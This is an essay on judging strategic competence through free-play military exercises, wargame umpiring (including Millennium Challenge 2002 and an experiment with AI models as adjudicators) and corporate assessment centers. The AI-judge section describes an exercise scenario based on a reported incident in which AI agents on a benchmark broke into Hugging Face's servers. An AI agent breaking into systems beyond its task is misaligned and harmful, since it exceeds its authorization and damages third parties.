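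This is much better evidence about a commander than a win or a loss alone. Hanks had told his superior what he expected the enemy to think, and the enemy then bombarded the place where Hanks expected them to look for him. In the laboratory games' terms, he reasoned one level above an opponent who was planning against a by-the-book defender. An enemy who reasoned one level further would have shelled the gullies. But other explanations remain. The terrain alone might have persuaded Hanks to leave the passes, and an attacker might shell a pass before entering it whatever he believed about the defenders. The attackers had also marched through mountains almost all night. And since the sergeants came up with the idea for the ambushes, some of what looks like the captain's strategic competence was his readiness to listen to them.

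Hanks then sent three of his armored vehicles to raid the enemy battalion's assembly area and keep the battalion off balance. He wrongly assumed that the battalion had put all its antitank missiles with its leading company. It had kept some with the main body, and a volley of them destroyed all three vehicles.

Later that day Hanks saw an enemy company withdraw and reported it, and headquarters sent a friendly platoon in pursuit. The platoon drove into a hidden antitank team that Hanks could not see from his position, and was lost. He had now been wrong twice in one day about where the enemy's antitank weapons were. An assessor might reasonably conclude that he was better at predicting what an enemy would expect than at allowing for what he had not seen. That would be useful to know before promoting a captain, though two mistakes are hardly enough to be sure.

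An assessor would also have to be careful about what to penalize. Hanks's raid was an error of overboldness, and *Preparing for War*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' main doctrine manual, tells commanders to treat such errors by junior leaders leniently and errors of timidity severely.

The account has a weakness as evidence, because Hanks wrote it himself after he knew the outcome, and he warns that the conversations in it are not exact quotations. He is candid about his errors, but anyone rating him would need notes that someone else took before the shells fell.

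### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over free play concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that cost $250 million. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as an experiment that Congress ordered, with 13,500 troops at 25 locations and both live and simulated forces. The command wanted to test a concept called rapid decisive operations. Two supporting ideas mattered most in the later dispute. Effects-based operations meant combining diplomatic, economic and other pressure with military force to influence an enemy. Operational net assessment was an intelligence database that treated the enemy as a system of connected parts, so that planners could predict the effects of putting pressure on one part.

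The scenario, set in 2007, pitted an American task force (Blue) against a rogue general (Red) who controlled much of a country on the Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the general. Jones writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that General Buck Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, had said publicly that the exercise was free play and that Van Riper had the opportunity to win.

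Van Riper explained his side in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) recounts that the Pentagon declassified part of it only after eleven years and reviews by five agencies. Van Riper had tried twice to open talks and failed. Blue had sent an ultimatum that expired on July 27, and early that morning a second group of its amphibious ships came through the straits. He thought Blue would attack at the deadline and decided to strike first.

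Blue could intercept almost anything electronic, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier and had control towers signal to his aircraft with lights. On July 26, he rehearsed over land with about two-thirds of the planes he meant to use, and Blue did not react. He then attacked with missiles from commercial ships and from aircraft that kept radio silence. Jones reports that the strike sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within ten minutes.

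The control group ruled that the attack had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the group had worked backward from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had assessed the damage separately and found far heavier losses. He later removed every hit by an air-launched missile, because the simulation had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting those missiles down, but his total fell by only one ship, a cruiser.

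Red had been under restrictions from the beginning. It could not start a major attack between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, because there were too few people to run the simulation around the clock. The controllers had also forbidden Red to interfere while Blue's ships and advance troops moved into the Gulf during a 17-day gap before play began. After the attack, the restrictions tightened. The night rules changed twice in two days, and one version allowed Blue's ground forces, but not Red's, to start a fight at night.

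On July 29 the exercise director began giving orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. One order was for Red to switch on certain air-defense radars so that Blue could find and strike them. If that failed, the controllers would turn them off. Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander and stayed on as an adviser. On August 5, Blue found that it lacked the troops to take four islands, so the controllers had Red write a surrender for two of them. Blue's sensors also failed to find the Red general, and the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on August 9.

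Van Riper concluded that the result had been settled by July 31 at the latest and that nobody could credibly call the event anything more than training.

### The organizers' defense

Kernan and Cash answered the criticism at their briefing in September 2002. Kernan mainly argued that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. Troops and aircraft were waiting at nine live sites, and because of the war in Afghanistan, Kernan had the transport planes for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemical weapons, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere, but Kernan could do neither. He said he regretted using the words "free play".

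He also argued that the attack had succeeded partly by accident. The live ships had to use fixed training lanes near the coast, and the simulation automatically moved the virtual fleet to their location. The fleet therefore sat in plain view of the shore, when the Navy would normally have kept it over the horizon. The ships' automatic defenses had started shooting at simulated airliners and merchant ships, so the operators had switched the defenses off.

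These flaws make the number of ships sunk nearly worthless as a measure of either side's skill. The naval officer's recount addressed only one error in the simulation and could not show what would have happened to a fleet farther out. The case for refloating the ships is also strong. Jones quotes Micah Zenko, who has written a book on red teams (groups that challenge an organization's plans by thinking like its enemy). Zenko points out that a fifth of the forces were training live and could not have trained realistically without the fleet.

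The later scripting is harder to defend. Kernan insisted that nobody had preconceived anything, but that is hard to reconcile with the controllers ordering a surrender because Blue could not take the islands. The reasons given for banning chemical weapons also varied. The exercise director told Van Riper that using them did not fit the character he was playing. A few days later, the controllers said that Blue's response would require a higher secrecy level than the exercise had. The most convincing reason is the one about the aircraft, which Kernan gave reporters. Cash repeated the director's reason, but Van Riper wrote that the character's official profile clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded.

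Some of the scripting suited the experiment's purpose. Kernan admitted that the controllers had forced the Blue commander into a risky raid. They wanted to see how fast his headquarters could gather intelligence and plan the raid, whether or not he won. A scripted emergency can test that speed well, but it can't show that a new way of fighting defeats an enemy who adapts.

The organizers partly acknowledged the defeat. Cash said that operational net assessment was supposed to reveal everything and had obviously failed, and Kernan said that neither it nor effects-based operations was ready. Van Riper had criticized those two ideas most. According to Jones, the official final report used milder language, describing the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful".

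An older case shows the danger of canceling losses and then forgetting them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) describes a game that Japan's navy played before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which several Japanese carriers were sunk. The umpires put the carriers back because they did not want to offend the officers who had planned the operation, and American forces then sank the actual carriers in the battle. Restoring a ship is harmless if it lets people continue training and the loss stays on record as something to explain.

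The opening of Millennium Challenge is much better evidence about people's strategic competence than its end. Van Riper used a rehearsal to test whether Blue was alert before he risked everything, and by using couriers he took away an advantage that Blue was counting on. Kernan hinted that Van Riper had also worked out when the exercise schedule would force Blue to act. If so, part of his success came from understanding the exercise rather than the enemy, although he wrote that he had no access to Blue's information.

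Cash, who could watch both sides, saw the attack coming. He said the Blue commander had sensed it too, while the commander's staff, who had the new database, had no idea. That seems to favor experienced judgment over the database, but Cash also wondered why nobody had acted to prevent the attack, and a commander has to respond to a threat as well as sense it.

The exercise could not test the ability to negotiate a settlement, because Blue rejected every offer of talks or a ceasefire. Van Riper accepted that the organizers could not have let negotiations succeed, since a settlement would have left thousands of troops with nothing to do, but he objected that Blue didn't pretend to negotiate as a way of hiding its intentions.

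### What an army pays for freedom

The most important limits on an exercise may be the ones that organizers impose after a player has made a clever move. The rules at Twentynine Palms gave the enemy extra lives, but Hanks could plan for that, and an observer could judge how he did so. In Millennium Challenge, the controllers took over Red's radars and so lost the chance to study the decisions of Red's player. Blue's commander could also no longer show what he could do against someone who was trying to beat him, so his victories after July 29 provide almost no evidence about his competence.

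Even well-run free play makes people hard to compare. Another captain in Hanks's exercise defended different ground against a different unit, which may have been better rested. With one run per person, an assessor can describe how someone thought but can't say how well another captain would have done in the same situation.

Free play can also deprive units of the practice they came for. Hanks expected to have three days to build his defense, which would have been good practice at an important task. A closed route delayed his armored vehicles, which then went to the wrong place, and he ended up with less than 24 hours. He had to give up the depth he had planned and rely on surprise. An observer learned more about his ability to adjust, but his Marines got less practice at preparing a position. At worst, if the rules don't let a destroyed unit rejoin the exercise, a mistake on the first morning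 may cause it to miss the rest of an expensive week of training.

Kernan said he would prefer to do more such experiments in simulation, where the organizers can stop, go back and try again until they have enough data. Simulation would also help with assessment, because thirty captains could each defend the same passes against opponents who had not seen the earlier attempts, and each side could still act freely. But the captains would not face the conditions Furness wanted from the desert. By the evening after the ambush, Hanks had slept for about an hour in the past 24, and the next order, to move his company to a city in the dark, was already on its way.

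## How umpires decide what happened

A battle on a map or a computer is easier to repeat than one in the desert, but somebody has to decide what each order achieved. Militaries call this adjudication, and the people who do it umpires or adjudicators. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) adopts the analyst Peter Perla's definition of a war game as a model of warfare, without actual forces, in which events and the players' decisions affect each other. The umpire connects the two by telling players what their decisions led to.

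Suppose the brigade commander with two valleys to defend fights the battle on a map. She plans to fight in the southern valley, so she orders her engineers to build dummy positions in the northern one and transmit fake radio traffic. Another officer plays the enemy commander and knows only what the umpire tells him his scouts have found. If the umpire rules that the scouts saw through the deception, he attacks in the south and she looks bad at deception. Her assessment then depends on the umpire's ruling, even though her orders would have been the same either way.

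Live exercises need fewer umpire rulings now that lasers register most direct hits, but they still need some. One U.S. Marine Corps manual for landing exercises calls for umpires with every element of the landing force. In 2002, after most of a fleet was counted as sunk in the Millennium Challenge exercise, the controllers ruled that those ships were afloat again.

### From dice to judgment

At first, umpires in Kriegsspiel, the Prussian army's wargame, decided most outcomes by following a rulebook. Georg von Reisswitz, a junior officer, showed the game to the king in 1824, and the king ordered a set for every regiment. Players wrote orders as if to real troops and handed them to an umpire, who moved blocks across a map and showed each side only the enemy troops it could see. Each turn represented two minutes, and tables gave the distance troops could cover in that time. A cavalry squadron,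 for example, could move 400 paces over open ground but only 100 up a slope. Dice determined the casualties.

Umpires had some discretion even then, since they decided how soldiers would understand a badly written order and whether a messenger got through. They gained much more after Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) recounts that many people credited the victories partly to war gaming, and that letting the game director judge outcomes became more popular as the practice spread. Lieutenant Wilhelm Meckel complained in the 1870s that the rules kept umpires from using their expertise and could never cover everything that might happen in a battle. He added that calculating casualties slowed the game without much affecting what players did, and that few officers would take the trouble to learn the rules. Meckel kept the dice and the loss tables,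 but in 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping those too and letting the umpire decide everything.

Free Kriegsspiel was easier to learn, and the army was short of umpires. But it made players harder to compare, because experienced officers may judge the same map differently, while umpires using the same table and die roll should reach the same result.

### One deception, four rulings

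Wargamers today use both approaches and some in between. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) takes its definitions of the main approaches from a US Naval War College handbook and from Tom Mouat, a British wargame designer. The commander's dummy defense shows how much can depend on the choice of approach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the umpires roll a 20-sided die to decide whether the defense fools the enemy's scouts, and that the die comes up 10.

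In rigid adjudication, rules and data set in advance decide the result. If the table gives dummy positions a 60 percent chance of fooling drones at night, the commander needs to roll 9 or more on a 20-sided die for her deception to work. The umpire's opinion of her doesn't affect the result, but neither does any clever detail of her plan that the table doesn't cover.

In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules provide a result that the lead adjudicator may change or overrule. For example, he might notice that no vehicle tracks lead to a player's dummy positions and raise the number she needs to 10, so that her deception only just works. Halsey Alfa, a Naval War College program that repeatedly games a Pacific war against a nearly equal navy, uses this method. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that the program's tables draw on real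 operations, exercises, intelligence and earlier student games, and that all the teams can consult most of them.

In free adjudication, the umpire relies on professional judgment and experience. The umpire in this example thinks that a competent enemy would see through most dummy positions and requires a roll of at least 12, which gives the player a 45 percent chance of success. The deception fails. An umpire could also announce the result without rolling a die. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, a guide from the US defense information center CSIAC, says that free adjudication can handle situations that no rulebook foresaw, but that it takes a lot of staff time and leaves room for bias. Prussian officers had turned to it partly because rulebooks were slow to use. Rulebooks may be faster now because a computer can do the arithmetic.

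In a panel of independent estimates, several people each judge the chance of success and reveal their answers simultaneously, so that nobody can copy the senior officer. The panel then uses the median. If five umpires say 40, 45, 50, 55 and 90 percent, the median is 50 and the commander needs an 11. She rolls a 10, so the deception fails. If the panel had used the average, which is 56, she would have needed a 10 and succeeded because of the one estimate of 90 percent. Mouat prefers the median in groups of fewer than about twenty for this reason. He also records the spread of the estimates, because disagreement among experts is informative.

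The same orders and the same roll produced two successes and two failures because the umpires set different odds, from 45 to 60 percent. An assessor could remove some of the luck by recording the odds instead of the result. The odds still depend on the umpire, but they differ much less than a success and a failure do.

In closed adjudication, the umpires decide without the players present, while in open adjudication the players can join the discussion. Open adjudication makes rulings easier to understand and lets players supply facts that an umpire has missed. But if the game is supposed to assess the players, an officer who argues well may score higher than another officer with the same plan.

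### The umpire as a player

In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that umpires are the dominant players in a game, though people wrongly treat them as impartial controllers. A player commanding a brigade chooses only what her own side attempts, while the umpire decides what both sides' attempts achieve and so creates the situation everyone must respond to next. Downes-Martin thinks that common methods of umpiring fail on unfamiliar strategic problems, such as a regional nuclear war, where there is little data or experience to guide a ruling.

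Reid Pauly, a political scientist who examined the records of Cold War nuclear games, told a forum described by Burns and colleagues that American policymakers had been reluctant to use nuclear weapons in the games. In one of the few games with a nuclear strike, the team playing the Soviet Union had submitted a preemptive strike as a contingency order but never got the chance to give the order itself. Someone at the forum suggested that the control team should have asked whether the players wanted the strike carried out, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. A researcher who counted the strike as the players' decision would partly be measuring the control team's choices.

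Umpires also have little time. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for the Naval War College's large games, told the same forum that a schedule of two moves a day leaves about two hours for rulings. In one game, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. On that schedule, a team of umpires would have to handle nearly six orders a minute, and sorting them can take a third of the time. Pellegrino also doubted that any expert could tell him how to repel 20 bombers at sea, because today's experts have practiced only in peacetime. In his view, free adjudication still follows rules, but each expert has developed his own from experience.

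Players also influence the outcome of a game. They choose what to attempt, and where both sides can read the tables, as at Halsey Alfa, they can work out beforehand what an attack is likely to achieve. Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the research organization CNA, argued at the forum that the main source of error is predicting human decisions, since even real decision makers can't reliably predict what they themselves would do. He concluded that more accurate combat models would add little to the accuracy of a game's story. He may be right about games meant to explore a future war, but an assessor comparing two commanders still has a problem if one of them had a lenient umpire.

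Downes-Martin also objects to making the players' decisions the main output of a game. According to Epstein's summary of the argument, the reasoning behind the decisions is more valuable. This gives assessors another reason to record what a commander expects before the umpire gives a ruling.

Epstein collects several remedies that wargamers have proposed for the umpire's influence. Downes-Martin wants analysts to study adjudicators' behavior as they study the players'. A 2004 CNA report recommends writing down the main assumptions behind each ruling, because umpires who lose track of them end up breaking the game's rules. The British defense ministry's 2023 *Influence Wargaming Handbook* recommends recording the reasons for a ruling and how confident the umpires are in it. It also suggests rotating the adjudicators, having somebody challenge their rulings, and trying several techniques to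 see whether their results agree. Epstein adds an outside audit of the record by someone who did not write the rules.

Recording the reasons for rulings probably helps assessors of commanders the most for the effort involved. If the record shows that a deception failed because there were no vehicle tracks, an assessor can decide how much that oversight should count. Rotating umpires needs more care, because commanders are judged unfairly if some get strict umpires and others get lenient ones. It works best if every commander faces the same mix. A panel multiplies the work by the number of members, so in a game with hundreds of orders per move, it is realistic only for the few rulings on which the rest of the battle depends.

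### Epstein's experiment with AI judges

Some military institutions have begun to use AI for part of this work. A few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year, according to the college's online journal, War Room (2026). *From Strategy to Code*, from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes a trial in which language models applied a game's rules, among other tasks. AI judges are also convenient for research because they can rule on the same move again without remembering their first ruling.

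Epstein used this to compare the four methods on nine games of an exercise. The exercise was about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, acted over six one-month turns. A fixed script supplied the 42 actions in each game, 378 in all. Each action came with a claimed chance of success and arguments for and against.

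Under the exercise's rulebook, the claimed chance sets a target for a 20-sided die:

target = (100 - claimed percentage) / 5 + 1

Each argument in favor adds one point to the die roll and each argument against subtracts one, up to a total of three points either way, plus any adjustment for resources. In one case, the claimed chance of success was 60 percent and the target was 9. The die showed 10 and the bonus was 2, so the action succeeded with a total of 12. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action and roll, set the target at 12 and gave no bonus, so the action failed.

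Epstein replayed all 378 actions in this way, always with the original rolls. Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5 each judged the actions under two methods. Under the semi-rigid method, they started from the rulebook's numbers and explained any change, and under the free method they set the numbers themselves. A panel added DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6 to these two and used the median of the four estimated chances. Epstein then ran the two single judges again to see how often each one's rulings differed between runs. The table shows the share of outcomes that changed from success to failure or the reverse.

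| Comparison | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 against itself | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against itself | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Judges given a starting number were bound to be more consistent, but the difference was strikingly large. Under the free method, asking the same judge again changed almost as many outcomes as replacing it with another company's AI. Under either method, the replacement changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than asking the same judge again, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference. The semi-rigid judges weren't consistent just because they copied the rulebook. Opus was more consistent than Gemini, even though Opus kept the rulebook's target in only 16 percent of its rulings and Gemini kept it in 93 percent.

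The more rulings a game involves, the more likely it is that a second run would change at least one of them. If a commander's result rested on ten rulings, each equally likely to change, the chance of at least one changing would be between a quarter and a half at the semi-rigid rates and about four in five at the free rates.

The panel changed 40 of the outcomes given by the rulebook, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because these changes largely offset each other, the number of successful actions rose by only 8, from 271 to 279. Someone comparing only the totals to check whether the panel was too lenient would have found almost nothing wrong. But if each action had been a different officer's most important decision, 40 officers would have received a different verdict for the same orders and the same luck.

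The changes also affected the exercise's conclusions. One published finding was that the next generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work. This happened in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. The finding depended on only 15 rulings, and the number of games changed every time Epstein ran a judge again. Another finding, that the actors would adopt a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every judge's first run, and a second run changed the number only once, to eight. Judging a commander by a single decisive battle is risky for the same reason, since the judgment depends on so little evidence.

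Epstein expected the panel to depart from the rulebook more often when its members disagreed, but it did so about equally often whether they agreed or not. This is a mild reason not to read too much into the spread of a panel's estimates. Members could also say they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

These results show how stable the rulings are but not which were correct, since a rulebook produces the same ruling every time, even when that ruling is wrong. The exercise has no right answers to compare the rulings with, and no human umpire has ruled on the same actions.

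This rulebook would also work poorly for testing people, because a player who claims a 90 percent chance needs to roll only a 3 before any bonus, while one who claims 60 percent needs a 9. Scripted players can't exploit this by inflating their claims, but ambitious officers soon would. Gemini's semi-rigid targets followed the players' claims almost as closely as the rulebook's did, while the panel's hardly followed them at all. A traditional rigid table avoids the problem because its numbers come from data rather than the player's claims.

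The test also used only one scenario, from a consultancy that Epstein founded, and the judges knew less about the state of the game than a human umpire would. The script stayed the same whatever the judges ruled. In a real game, a commander whose deception fails on the first day gives different orders on the second, so one changed ruling could alter the rest of the game.

### How far human umpires agree

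It is unclear whether human umpires are more consistent than these AI judges. Epstein found no earlier study that compared the methods with everything else held fixed. He plans to have two experienced wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI rulings. An article in War on the Rocks lists adjudication teams, players and the structure of the game among the variables that wargames generally leave uncontrolled.

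The closest human evidence comes from officers who rated computer-controlled soldiers, a task more like assessing a job candidate than making an umpire's ruling. In *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models* (Goerger, Darken and McGinnis, 2004), 182 US Army lieutenants and captains with experience of urban warfare watched the soldiers attack and defend a village. They answered 159 questions about the soldiers' performance, on forms adapted from the Army's own. The researchers judged the answers to 50 of the questions (31 percent) to be inconsistent between officers.

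They also found at least one of four biases in 53 percent of the officers. Sixteen percent stuck to an early verdict even when the soldiers' performance changed, and 30 percent gave overall ratings that did not follow from their ratings of the parts. The total probably overstates the problem because it includes the 13 percent who gave no definite answer to at least a fifth of the questions. One of them had explained that the simulation didn't provide enough information to judge, which an umpire should admit when it's true.

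The rating scale made a large difference to the scores, which could range from 0 to 1. Groups of officers who could answer only "go" or "no-go" rated the individual soldiers' skills at 0.82 and 0.92 on average. Groups with five or seven points to choose from averaged between 0.48 and 0.67 for the same behavior. A wargame could have a similar problem if one umpire had to declare each move a success or a failure and another could call it a partial success.

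None of these officers had to decide whether a deception worked, so their disagreements are a weak guide to how often umpires would differ. Any war college that keeps its players' orders could measure this directly by giving the orders from an old game to a second team of umpires, one move at a time and with the original die rolls, and counting how many outcomes changed.

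## Assessment centers for managers and executives

A commander can get a poor rating because her umpire was strict or her one task didn't suit her. An assessment center reduces both problems by having several trained assessors watch each candidate in several simulated tasks. Armies developed the method to choose junior officers, and companies later adopted it to choose managers. Psychologists have compared its ratings with candidates' later careers far more often than anyone has made that comparison for mock battles or wargames.

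### From the German army to AT&T

*Assessment centers do not measure competencies* (Dewberry, 2024) traces the method to the German armed forces of the late 1920s. By 1936 the army's selection system, under the psychologist Max Simoneit, had 114 psychologists at 16 stations. Each candidate spent two days with three psychologists, a colonel and a medical officer. He ran an obstacle course for 45 minutes, joined a discussion with other candidates, and taught a group of soldiers a mechanical task, such as making a coat hanger from a piece of wire. In another test he pulled as hard as he could on an electrified metal spring while a hidden camera photographed his face. The assessors then wrote a joint report on him. Centers no longer use the spring test, but their exercises today resemble the coat hanger test, in which assessors watched the candidate do a small part of an officer's job.

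Britain set up its War Office Selection Boards on the German model early in the Second World War. The United States followed with a program to select spies and saboteurs for the Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA. Henry Murray's team of psychologists assessed each candidate over three days. Candidates had to build a small structure while stooges undermined and criticized them, and they also faced a mock interrogation. The psychologists independently rated ten characteristics, such as emotional stability, using about six exercises for each, and then met to agree on a score. Modern centers still use this grid of characteristics and exercises, followed by a meeting to agree on scores. Murray and a colleague introduced the name "assessment center" in 1946.

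Such methods can inspire more confidence than they deserve. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the British methods during his national service in the Israeli army to evaluate candidates for officer training. His *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (2011) describes a test called the leaderless group challenge. As Big Think retells it, eight candidates had to get a telephone pole over a wall without letting the pole touch the ground. The assessors watched who took charge and who followed, and felt certain they could tell who would make a good officer. Every few months they compared their forecasts with the judgments of commanders at the officer school and found the forecasts "largely useless", but they went on rating new candidates with the same confidence. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity.

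Kahneman's account gives no correlation between the forecasts and the candidates' school reports, so it is hard to say how bad the forecasts were. Someone comparing the two for a few dozen candidates could easily miss a weak but real relationship. Either way, the assessors' confidence did not indicate how accurate they were.

Kahneman later had to improve how the army assessed recruits for combat roles. He chose a few criteria, wrote factual questions for each, and insisted that interviewers ask nothing else. Each recruit got a score on every criterion and an overall score. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Daniel Kahneman*, the army found over the following decades that this system led to better assignments.

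Douglas Bray, an American psychologist who had helped develop tests for airborne radar observers during the war, ran the first large test of an assessment center in business. Bray (2024), in *Reminiscing in Tempo*, recalls that his wartime unit had trouble finding a measure of performance to check its tests against. Course grades and instructors' opinions were unreliable, and almost nobody failed the training because the air force urgently needed observers. The unit therefore wrote its own performance checks and had specially assigned officers administer them, to keep testing separate from teaching.

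AT&T, the American telephone company, hired Bray to follow the careers of its managers. The company suited this research because it had a million employees and filled its higher posts from within. His Management Progress Study began in 1956 and covered 422 men. Four experts rated each man based on his stay at the assessment center, judging qualities such as the abilities that intelligence tests measure, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Bray & Howard (1980)*. The researchers interviewed the men and their bosses over the years and assessed the men again after twenty years. AT&T used this first center for research and later introduced a revised version to make selection decisions.

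By the end, the researchers had lost 37 percent of the men. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Bray & Howard (1983)* gives the levels reached by the remaining 266. Level 3 was normal for college graduates. There were 101 men at that level, 118 below it and 47 above it, including three at the level of vice-president. Nobody had become a president. An assessor who predicted that nobody would rise above level 3 would have been right about 82 percent of these men without meeting any of them, so the share of correct predictions is a poor measure of a center's value. A correlation is better because it shows whether men with higher ratings tended to rise further.

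*Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987) collected 33 correlations between overall ratings and career advancement, measured by salary, promotions or the level reached. The average was .30. Promotion is a safer criterion when the people who decide on it have not seen the ratings, which is a good reason to run a center as research first, as AT&T did.

Such a study is harder to keep going for decades than to start. When the psychologist Ann Howard joined Bray in 1975, some of the records were in Ohio and the rest were jammed into various file cabinets, and the team had missed some follow-up interviews.

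Many other companies sent visitors to AT&T in the 1960s to learn about the method. One visitor was William Byham of the retailer J.C. Penney, who later founded a consulting firm with Bray. In 1969, only 12 organizations outside the military ran assessment centers. Byham published an article on the method in the Harvard Business Review in 1970, and within a few years hundreds of organizations ran them. Gaugler and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 2,000 by 1987. The US Army has since returned to the idea with its Command Assessment Program for choosing commanders.

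### One candidate's day

Hermelin, Lievens and Robertson, in *The Validity of Assessment Centres for the Prediction of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, set minimal requirements for an assessment center. It must last at least two hours, combine two or more selection methods, and produce an overall rating. At least one method must be a simulation in which assessors directly observe the candidates. Most centers do much more. Those that Gaugler and colleagues reviewed used seven methods on average, and assessors observed candidates for one to three days.

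The designers of an assessment center start with a job analysis. They interview people who know the job, list its most important tasks, and work out which qualities, called dimensions or competencies, someone needs to do them well. Meriac, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions*, found 135 names for dimensions in 48 samples of candidates, but could sort them all into seven groups: problem solving, stress tolerance, influencing others, awareness of others, communication, organizing and planning, and drive. None of the seven is specifically about dealing with an opponent.

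The designers then write exercises that call for these qualities and train the assessors, who are usually managers from the organization. One American government body gave its assessors 32 hours of training, while a British police program gave its assessors a day.

Suppose a parcel company needs someone to run its northern region, and Pruitt, who manages one of its depots, attends an assessment center as a candidate. Her first exercise is an in-basket, a set of 20 letters, messages and reports that she works through alone. According to the instructions, the previous regional head has left suddenly, it is Sunday afternoon, and on Monday morning Pruitt leaves for a week in which nobody can reach her. She has 90 minutes to write down what she wants done about each item.

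The company's largest customer complains about late deliveries and mentions that its contract ends next week. A driver resigns because a rival firm pays better. A newspaper cutting reports that the same rival has leased a warehouse across the road from that customer. There is also a budget form, an invitation to speak at a lunch, and a mechanic's note that four vans have worn brakes.

A candidate who works through the pile in order might apologize to the customer, accept the resignation and throw away the cutting. Pruitt reads everything first and concludes that the rival is about to bid for her largest customer and is hiring drivers who know the customer's sites. She tells her deputy to visit the customer on Monday with an offer and to quietly find out how many other drivers the rival has approached. She takes the four vans off the road and declines the lunch. But she overlooks that losing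 the vans will make Monday's deliveries to the same customer late again, and she answers the driver in two curt lines.

The assessor who reads her replies is supposed to note evidence, such as "connected the cutting with the resignation," before he draws a conclusion, such as "strategic thinker." On a scale of 1 to 5, he gives her 4 for problem solving, 4 for organizing and planning, and 3 for influencing others.

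Pruitt has shown that she can read a rival's intentions from scattered clues, which is part of strategic competence. But the rival is fictional and can't respond to her offer, so the in-basket exercise can't show how she would adjust if he undercut it.

In a role play, Pruitt meets a trained role player acting as the customer's purchasing director, who can bluff or threaten to leave. In a leaderless group discussion, she and five other candidates have to divide a budget among their departments. This is the closest thing to a contest at most centers, but it is hard to score fairly because Pruitt will find it easier to stand out among five timid candidates than among five forceful ones. In a case analysis, she reads a file on a company that her employer might buy and writes a recommendation.

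After each exercise, the assessors rate her independently. The table shows her invented ratings.

| | In-basket | Group discussion | Role play | Case analysis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Organizing and planning | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Influencing others | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 |

The assessors then meet, present their evidence and produce an overall rating. Some centers calculate it, which would give Pruitt 3.25. In others, the assessors discuss each candidate until they agree. They might settle on 4 because her case analysis impressed them, or on 3 because the regional head spends so much time in meetings. Hermelin and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between centers that calculate and centers that discuss. However, results varied between centers by little more than chance would produce, so the researchers were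 unlikely to detect one.

### How well the overall rating predicts

In 1987, Gaugler and colleagues combined 107 correlations from 50 studies. The correlations ranged from -.25, where higher-rated candidates did worse, to .78. The average was .29, which rose to .37 after corrections for range restriction and for the unreliability of the criterion. Two bosses who rate the same manager often disagree, so even a perfect assessment could not correlate perfectly with their ratings. Researchers therefore divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability to estimate how well the center predicts performance itself rather than one boss's opinion of it.

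The corrected average was .36 for ratings of job performance but .53 for ratings of a manager's potential. The higher figure is less impressive than it seems, because a boss who judges potential is making the same kind of forecast as the assessors and may share their idea of what a future executive looks and sounds like. Predictions were better when the assessors were psychologists rather than managers, when candidates rated each other, and when the center used more kinds of exercises and tests. Longer training for assessors made no measurable difference.

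Hermelin and colleagues updated the estimate in 2007 with 27 correlations from studies completed since 1985, covering 5,850 people. They used only supervisors' ratings to measure job performance. The average correlation was .17. Correcting for range restriction raised it to .20, and also correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to .28, with a 95 percent interval from .24 to .32.

The newer results were worse than the drop from .36 to .28 suggests. Before correction, the averages were .25 and .17, and Hermelin and colleagues made a larger correction because they assumed supervisors' ratings were less reliable than the earlier analysis had. They suggest that companies had begun to screen candidates more heavily before sending them to an expensive center, so the people who arrived were more alike. They have some evidence for this, since intelligence tests given at the same stage as the centers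 correlated only .10 with performance, compared with .22 to .29 when employers used such tests alone.

Small studies may also have made the method look better than it is. Twenty of the 27 correlations were above the average, which gives large studies more weight, and Gaugler and colleagues had also found that smaller studies tended to report higher correlations. This can happen when researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing results.

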